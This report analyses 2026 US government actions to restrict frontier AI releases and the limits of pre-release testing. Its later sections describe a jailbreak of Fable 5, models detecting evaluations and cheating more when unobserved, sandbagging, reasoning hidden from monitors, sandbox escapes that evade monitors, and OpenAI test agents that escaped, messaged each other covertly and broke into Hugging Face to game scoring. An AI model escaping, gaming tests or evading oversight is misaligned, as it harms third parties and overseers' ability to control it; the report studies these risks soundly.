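In the summer of 2026, the US government began to use the kind of power that Amodei and Lifland want it to have. It had no licensing law for AI models, so officials used an export rule to take one company's model off the market and asked another company to limit its launch.

### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration had spent more than a year removing rules on AI, but it became more cautious after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model. In May, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said officials were preparing a vetting system modelled on drug approval, according to *US government to vet new models*.

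The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than that. He had pulled an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he thought it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The final version cut this to 30.

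The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do well enough on the test to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it first. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days.

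Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer may skip the review. The order doesn't give officials the power to object before the time runs out, a power the FDA had under the 1938 drug law.

Some lawyers expected the review to become less voluntary over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary rules tend to become expected once most of an industry follows them. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

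### The directive on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

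At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

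Lutnick did not explain the security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood from conversations with officials that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Because Fable is Mythos with more safeguards, a serious jailbreak could give anyone with an account the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Some anonymous sources also told reporters that officials feared a China-linked group would gain access to Mythos this way, a claim that The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats as unconfirmed.

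Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the result.

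Officials may have worried less about those particular flaws than about what a variation on the method might unlock, which would be a reasonable concern. Anthropic itself says that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. But every strong model that relies on safeguards has the same weakness. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, hardly any developer could release a new one.

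The shutdown also took a tool away from defenders. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The Commerce Department had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knows of no earlier case in which the United States applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

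The letter cited two legal provisions. One lets the department require licences when an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first provision an odd choice, because Lutnick barred foreigners from every country and named no military use.

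The harder legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Sending a model's weights abroad would probably count, and so would giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the "deemed export" doctrine treats as shipping it to the person's home country. But someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

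The department could reply that a foreign rival might collect enough of the model's answers to distil it. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software, which the deemed-export rules exempt even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. The comparison isn't conclusive, because distillation may be easier, but it suggests that the department was stretching the law.

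An "is informed" letter may also be of little use against published weights, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely distributed. The case for early action is strongest for these weights.

### Security or politics?

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the export letter arrived. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March, as Transformer reported at the time, and a federal judge in California ruled the designation illegal in August. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in Lawfare that the letter was "standardless" and rested on disputed technical facts and "personality conflicts". Lutnick's public explanation did little to dispel that suspicion. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as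 Fortune (2026) reports, by which he could have meant a technical repair or a political one.

Other evidence points to a security motive. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Glasswing, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the models' safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this when a member of Congress asked him in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The White House had also worried about access to Mythos since the spring, and less than two weeks after the letter it asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

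It seems more likely that a nervous government acted in a hurry, though the bad relations may have made officials more willing to send an order before trying a request. It is hard for outsiders to tell, because the department did not publish its evidence. It didn't publish the letter either, but Bloomberg printed it four days later. This secrecy is a problem even if the motive was proper, because a decision made for good reasons would have looked the same as one made for bad reasons.

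### How Fable came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users around the world could use Fable again the next day.

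Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new misuse classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But when members of Congress pressed Kessler on who had analysed the risk, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI thought well of the old safeguards, it is unclear why the department had to take the model away to get new ones, though CAISI may have formed that opinion only after 12 June.

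Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Officials can test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's staff will help them.
- **Warnings.** Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- **Resources.** It will set aside staff and a significant amount of computing for joint research and government testing.
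- **A common standard.** It will work with officials and other companies on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic was already doing some of this. But it promised early access as Lutnick lifted the ban, four weeks after Trump's order had left such access entirely optional. The Next Web wrote that the conditions looked like "the price of getting back online".

### The request to OpenAI

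On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small set of partners approved by the government. No US administration had previously asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied the next day. It said in a statement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. About 20 companies got access. Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House decided, but they describe sending the government a list and getting feedback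 on it in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

The restriction was short. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would make GPT-5.6 generally available two days later, after technical tests and discussions with officials (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). A White House official denied that the administration had cleared the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

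That was formally correct, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But the request came while the best model from OpenAI's closest competitor was offline under a government order, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as an instruction.

### The August framework and the September accord

Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) noted in June that the voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Trump had already set its outline, and he did not require the agencies to publish the details. Ropes & Gray observed that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, because the criteria are secret and the public gets no chance to comment on them.

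The framework has two gaps that matter for release rules. The NSA's test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as covered if it was mediocre at hacking. The review also reportedly leaves out open-weight models, although nobody can reverse their release.

On 29 September Trump signed a broader accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models did not sign. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes the accord as a set of safety promises that originally had no dates and still has no penalties. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding". The accord may bind the companies morally, and a company that openly broke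 a promise made beside the president would risk his anger, but nobody could take it to court.

### The SI Force

In October the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the SI Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The SI Force also assigned Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up ways to report AI incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

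The SI Force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates for the September promises. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review whether the company has complied.

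These are useful steps, given how many companies scored zero on internal audits in SaferAI's study. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors' work itself has no deadline. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31, then release several models before the auditor reported on any of them.

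The administration has also come into closer contact with CAISI, the office that tests the models. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Closer contact could help the government act on test results faster, but it could also make it easier for a president's staff to influence a finding about a company they like or dislike.

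### Does a developer now need approval?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, Transformer, 4 December 2026) is partly right that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The best evidence for this is the GPT-5.6 launch, when customers needed the government's clearance for nearly two weeks. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

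However, the order rules out licensing, and the White House publicly denies that it grants permission. The dates agreed in December do not require a company to wait for a decision before releasing a model. The known cases of officials clearing individual customers come from a short period in June and July, before the framework existed.

The current system is closer to a veto than a licence. A developer may release a frontier model without asking permission, but officials have shown that they can force it off the market within hours, so a prudent developer asks first. This gives the government much of a licensing authority's power over hosted American models, but the administration has taken on none of the duties that normally come with that power, such as publishing a standard and answering applications.

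### Notice, criteria, equal treatment and appeal

People can reasonably expect a rule that can shut down a product to provide warning, published criteria, the same treatment for similar cases, and a way to contest a mistake.

Anthropic had no useful warning about Fable. Emergencies sometimes justify acting without warning, as with the grounding of the Boeing 737-9s, but in that case everyone could see what had gone wrong. In a letter dated 18 June and published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concern and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. OpenAI fared somewhat better because it had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful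 new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The government did worse at explaining its criteria. Lutnick didn't say in June what Anthropic had to change, and the four House members had to ask what would get the controls lifted and who would decide. The government could disclose how dangerous a model must be before officials step in and still keep the NSA's test questions secret. There is a case for keeping the questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them.

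Anthropic has proposed one possible standard and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. AI companies shouldn't write the standard that governs their own products, but Anthropic is right that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

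The government treated the models differently. The eight others that could reproduce the demonstration stayed on the market. Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. Timing partly explains that difference, because Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

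Anthropic had almost no way to appeal. It could apply for export licences, but to the same department that had imposed the controls, and they were to last until that department sent another letter. Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. Trump's June order creates no enforceable rights, so it doesn't help a developer in court. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

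Anthropic got its model back by negotiating. According to The Next Web, it spent much of June in meetings with officials in Washington, and it could offer them staff, computing power and early access to future models. A small developer with the same complaint would have had much less to bargain with.

Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Flexibility is useful when models change every few weeks, and officials reversed their decision in 18 days, faster than most courts would have acted. But they could have moved as fast and still given Anthropic written reasons on 12 June, or sent the decision to another agency for review within a week.

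## Can tests before release show that a model is safe enough?

An official deciding whether to approve a model needs to know what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Most of the evidence for this comes from pre-release testing, in which the developer and outside experts measure the model's dangerous capabilities and try to defeat its safeguards. These tests can show quite convincingly that a model is dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it is safe, because testers can try only a limited number of things and the public will try others.

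### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It is a useful example because it explains why the company found one of its decisions hard. Anthropic's tests for biological weapons had five steps.

Testers first choose a threat by deciding who might do what with the model. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a test can miss a danger because nobody thought of it. Anthropic looked at the two weapons threats in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which are that a model could help people with basic training make known weapons or help well-funded teams develop new ones.

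The second step is to measure the capability with the safeguards off. A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and an attacker may find a way to get at it. Anthropic therefore ran its tests on known weapons with a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. The automated tests gave these scores:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Level Anthropic treats as notable |
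|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.77 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.56 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | 2 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 pathogens |

Mythos 5 would have fallen below a threshold that required more than 0.80 on both long tasks. It scored lower than the older Claude Opus 4.7 (0.82) on the first task because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic reasonably did not conclude that the newer model was less capable.

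Anthropic also ran experiments with people. The experiment that gave the strongest sign of danger from new weapons used a harmless task, planning a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant diseases, but two of the pairs without one did better than all three. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

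Six pairs are too few to show that non-specialists with the model are better than specialists. If all six had been equally good, the top two would both have been non-specialists one time in five by chance. The result does fit Anthropic's view that the model made up for the missing expertise. In a separate trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps.

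In the third step, testers attack the safeguards. Fable has classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and in Anthropic's own apps they pass such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had UK AISI and others attack the protections against hacking before launch, and it also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that breaking these protections was extremely difficult but not impossible. Amazon researchers still found the jailbreak that prompted the government's order in June.

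The next step is to estimate the remaining risk, which Anthropic did in words. It called the risk from known weapons low "but still not negligible", and the risk from new weapons low but higher than for any previous model. It was most worried about theft, because a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, although Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising this.

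Finally, the developer compares the results with its thresholds. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons, although it wasn't certain the model had. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, because it rarely had original ideas and tended to carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, so it blocked advanced biology research in Fable and planned to allow it only for vetted users.

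That was a sensible way to handle a borderline result, because it matters less which side of the threshold the model is on if the protections are already in place. But this works only for a hosted model. If Anthropic had been deciding whether to publish the weights, "probably just below the threshold" would have been a very poor reason to go ahead.

### Safety cases

A safety case joins these steps into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

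For a hosted AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it adds no more than a stated amount to the risk of a catastrophic attack. Several smaller claims have to support it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered the serious threats | A list of possible attackers and misuses that outside experts have reviewed | Nobody can list a danger they haven't thought of |
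| The model's dangerous abilities are limited | Tests with safeguards off, a good harness and expert users | Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work |
| Attackers can't get past the safeguards | Long attacks by skilled testers, repeated after every change | Someone may find a method the testers missed |
| Nobody will steal the weights | Security audits and simulated break-ins | A determined state might succeed |
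| The remaining risk is acceptable | A limit chosen beforehand and an estimate with its margin of error | Words such as "low" are hard to compare with a limit |

The developer doesn't always need every claim in the table. If a model is plainly too weak to help anyone build a weapon, the second claim is nearly enough by itself, and it hardly matters whether the filters work or a thief copies the weights. The argument that a stronger model is safe enough depends on its safeguards and security, and the evidence for those is worse.

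Some of the evidence can come only from the developer. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. Outsiders may also be unable to check the argument based on such evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a legitimate worry, but an authority that had to approve a model would need the unredacted version.

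### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose testers try 300 times to get forbidden help from a model, and the safeguards hold every time. How often might the safeguards fail in use? If the attempts are independent and typical of what users will send, statisticians can calculate an upper bound. They look for the failure rate *p* at which a run of 300 clean attempts would happen only 5% of the time:

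(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts are too few to rule out 1%. If people send the model ten million requests for forbidden help, about 100,000 would get through at a 1% failure rate.

Most of those 100,000 answers might be harmless because they were wrong, were easy to find elsewhere, or covered only one step of many. Still, a regulator would probably want a much lower bound. To lower it to ten failures in ten million requests, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure. They could automate the attempts, but a program would then have to judge the answers, and the machine-written prompts might look very little like a skilled attacker's.

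The calculation is also too optimistic about hostile users because it assumes that attempts are independent. The testers' attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 attempts are 30 wordings each of ten ideas, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have made only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is 26%.

Attackers also learn from their failures and repeat their successes. If one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards, testers who try 300 prompts at random have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of finding it. But once any user finds it, that user can reuse it and share it, and the safeguards will fail close to 100% of the time for everyone who knows the prompt. Persistence helps attackers too. If the safeguards fail at a constant rate of 1%, a person who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

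For these reasons, it is often more useful to measure how long skilled people need to break a model's safeguards. UK AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, though they still got past some safeguard in every system they tested. Several hours of work is a real obstacle for a casual user, but a much smaller one for a criminal group or for thousands of strangers who share what they find.

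### Models that recognise a test

Developers also test whether a model misbehaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, for instance by cheating on a task or sabotaging work. A clean result has the same weakness as 300 failed jailbreaks, since the model may still fail in situations that weren't tested. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

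AI models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to the laboratory Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found by examining Mythos 5's internal activity.

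Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes what it does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

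OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

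The two studies are compatible, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that a test score can be too high or too low, depending on what the model infers the test is measuring. Comparing test results with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, would help correct these errors, but most of that evidence arrives after release. UK AISI was rightly cautious about its own tests of Claude models. The models refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models had, but the institute could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they had detected the evaluation.

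The problem would be worse if a model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after having an AI review the model's written reasoning. That check works only as long as models write down their actual reasoning.

### Abilities that tests miss

A test also measures a model with the tools and methods available at the time. techUK, a trade association, notes in its summary of a UK AISI report that better harnesses remain a key way to get better performance from models. In one of Anthropic's biological design tasks, Mythos 5 did better on most measures when it had more time and could read eight graded reports of earlier attempts. Testers had also seen it invent citations and lose track of its instructions in long sessions, and Anthropic expected that a better harness could probably fix both problems. A safety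 case that relies on such weaknesses may be out of date within months.

Tests that are difficult enough are getting harder to write. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). As models finished most of the tasks, the results came to depend more on how researchers analysed them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could write software tasks fast enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year.

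In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the new results show some abilities still growing exponentially. At the original rate, time horizons grow eightfold in a year, so a tester who needs eight-hour tasks today would need 64-hour ones a year later. The models were less impressive where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That is mildly reassuring about the models,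 but it also means METR's researchers can't yet have them write the harder tests.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. UK AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test, because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run, and it resumed most of the paused tests around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions are necessary, but testing an agent with less access may also reveal less of what it could do for an attacker.

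### Watching a model after release

If tests can't show before release that a model is safe enough, more depends on monitoring it afterwards. A common method is to have another AI model read its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

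According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can't see this reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

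UK AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Because the models were told to escape, the results don't show how often they would try unprompted.

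These findings are more worrying for models that act on their own than for misuse. A developer can screen requests and answers to catch a person who asks for help with a weapon, without knowing how the model reasoned. But an agent's reasoning may be the best clue that it is quietly doing something its user didn't ask for, so monitoring is a weaker backstop against that danger.

### Approval with conditions

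Regulators in other fields rely on imperfect tests. Drug trials miss rare side effects, but regulators still require them and use the results to decide which drugs can be sold. An authority could similarly approve an AI model on the condition that the developer releases it to a limited group first, monitors its use, reports serious failures, tests it again after any important change, and withdraws it if new evidence shows it isn't safe enough.

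Monitoring can make imperfect safeguards much stronger. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who can make 300 attempts will probably get through, but one whose account is closed after ten attempts has about a 10% chance. Attackers can open new accounts, so the developer also has to make that difficult.

Developers can also loosen release conditions as evidence comes in. Anthropic launched Fable with broad filters so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. It changed the biology filters in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new filters diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. People who wanted help with laboratory results or coursework had put up with two months of unnecessary interruptions. Those interruptions seem justified as caution about a borderline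 model, and much less of a burden than withholding the model altogether would have been.

Conditions on release are of little use if nobody can enforce them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that government testers couldn't verify whether a model was safe to release, and that the company had no duty to listen to them. A law could create that duty more easily than it could make the testers able to verify safety.

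Conditional approval also depends on the first failures being small enough to learn from. This is plausible for hacking and fraud, where many minor incidents usually come before a major one. It is much less plausible for an engineered pandemic, since the first visible sign that a safeguard had failed might be the outbreak. A promise to withdraw the model later offers little protection against that kind of danger, so the developer needs stronger evidence before release.

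### Decisions that present tests can support

Tests give the best support to a decision to hold a model back. If a model completes a realistic attack with its safeguards off, that one success is enough to show that it needs protection. Tests can also support releasing a model that does badly on dangerous tasks even with a good harness and expert users. The model should score far below the danger threshold before the developer publishes its weights, because other people will retrain it and improve the tools around it for years.

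Current tests can justify releasing a model near or above a threshold through restricted access, or as a hosted public service with strong safeguards, monitoring and a working way to shut it off. They can't justify publishing the model's weights, because users could then remove the safeguards.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a powerful agent won't misbehave on its own, because the agent may recognise the tests and a monitor may miss what it does. A developer that wants to use or sell such an agent should limit what the agent can access and plan as if the tests missed something.

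## What happens to a capability that is held back?

A developer that decides not to release a model usually keeps it and continues testing it. Employees may also use it to write software, run experiments or help build the next model. In 2026 several models caused damage at this stage, sometimes without their developers noticing for months. Withholding a model also deprives people outside the developer of its benefits, and they lose more the longer it is withheld.

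### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into the company's systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of it, though GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give the main dates:

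| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message where other agents can find it |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide the test needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes a server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes hacking tests |
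| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet and three days after Hugging Face announced the incident. Some employees had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the agents' messages meant.

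The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company found no effect on its own customers' data.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note marking the removal.

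Many of the agents had a task that was probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed came from those 198. METR thinks the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts reported. They had already worked out the answers, but expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

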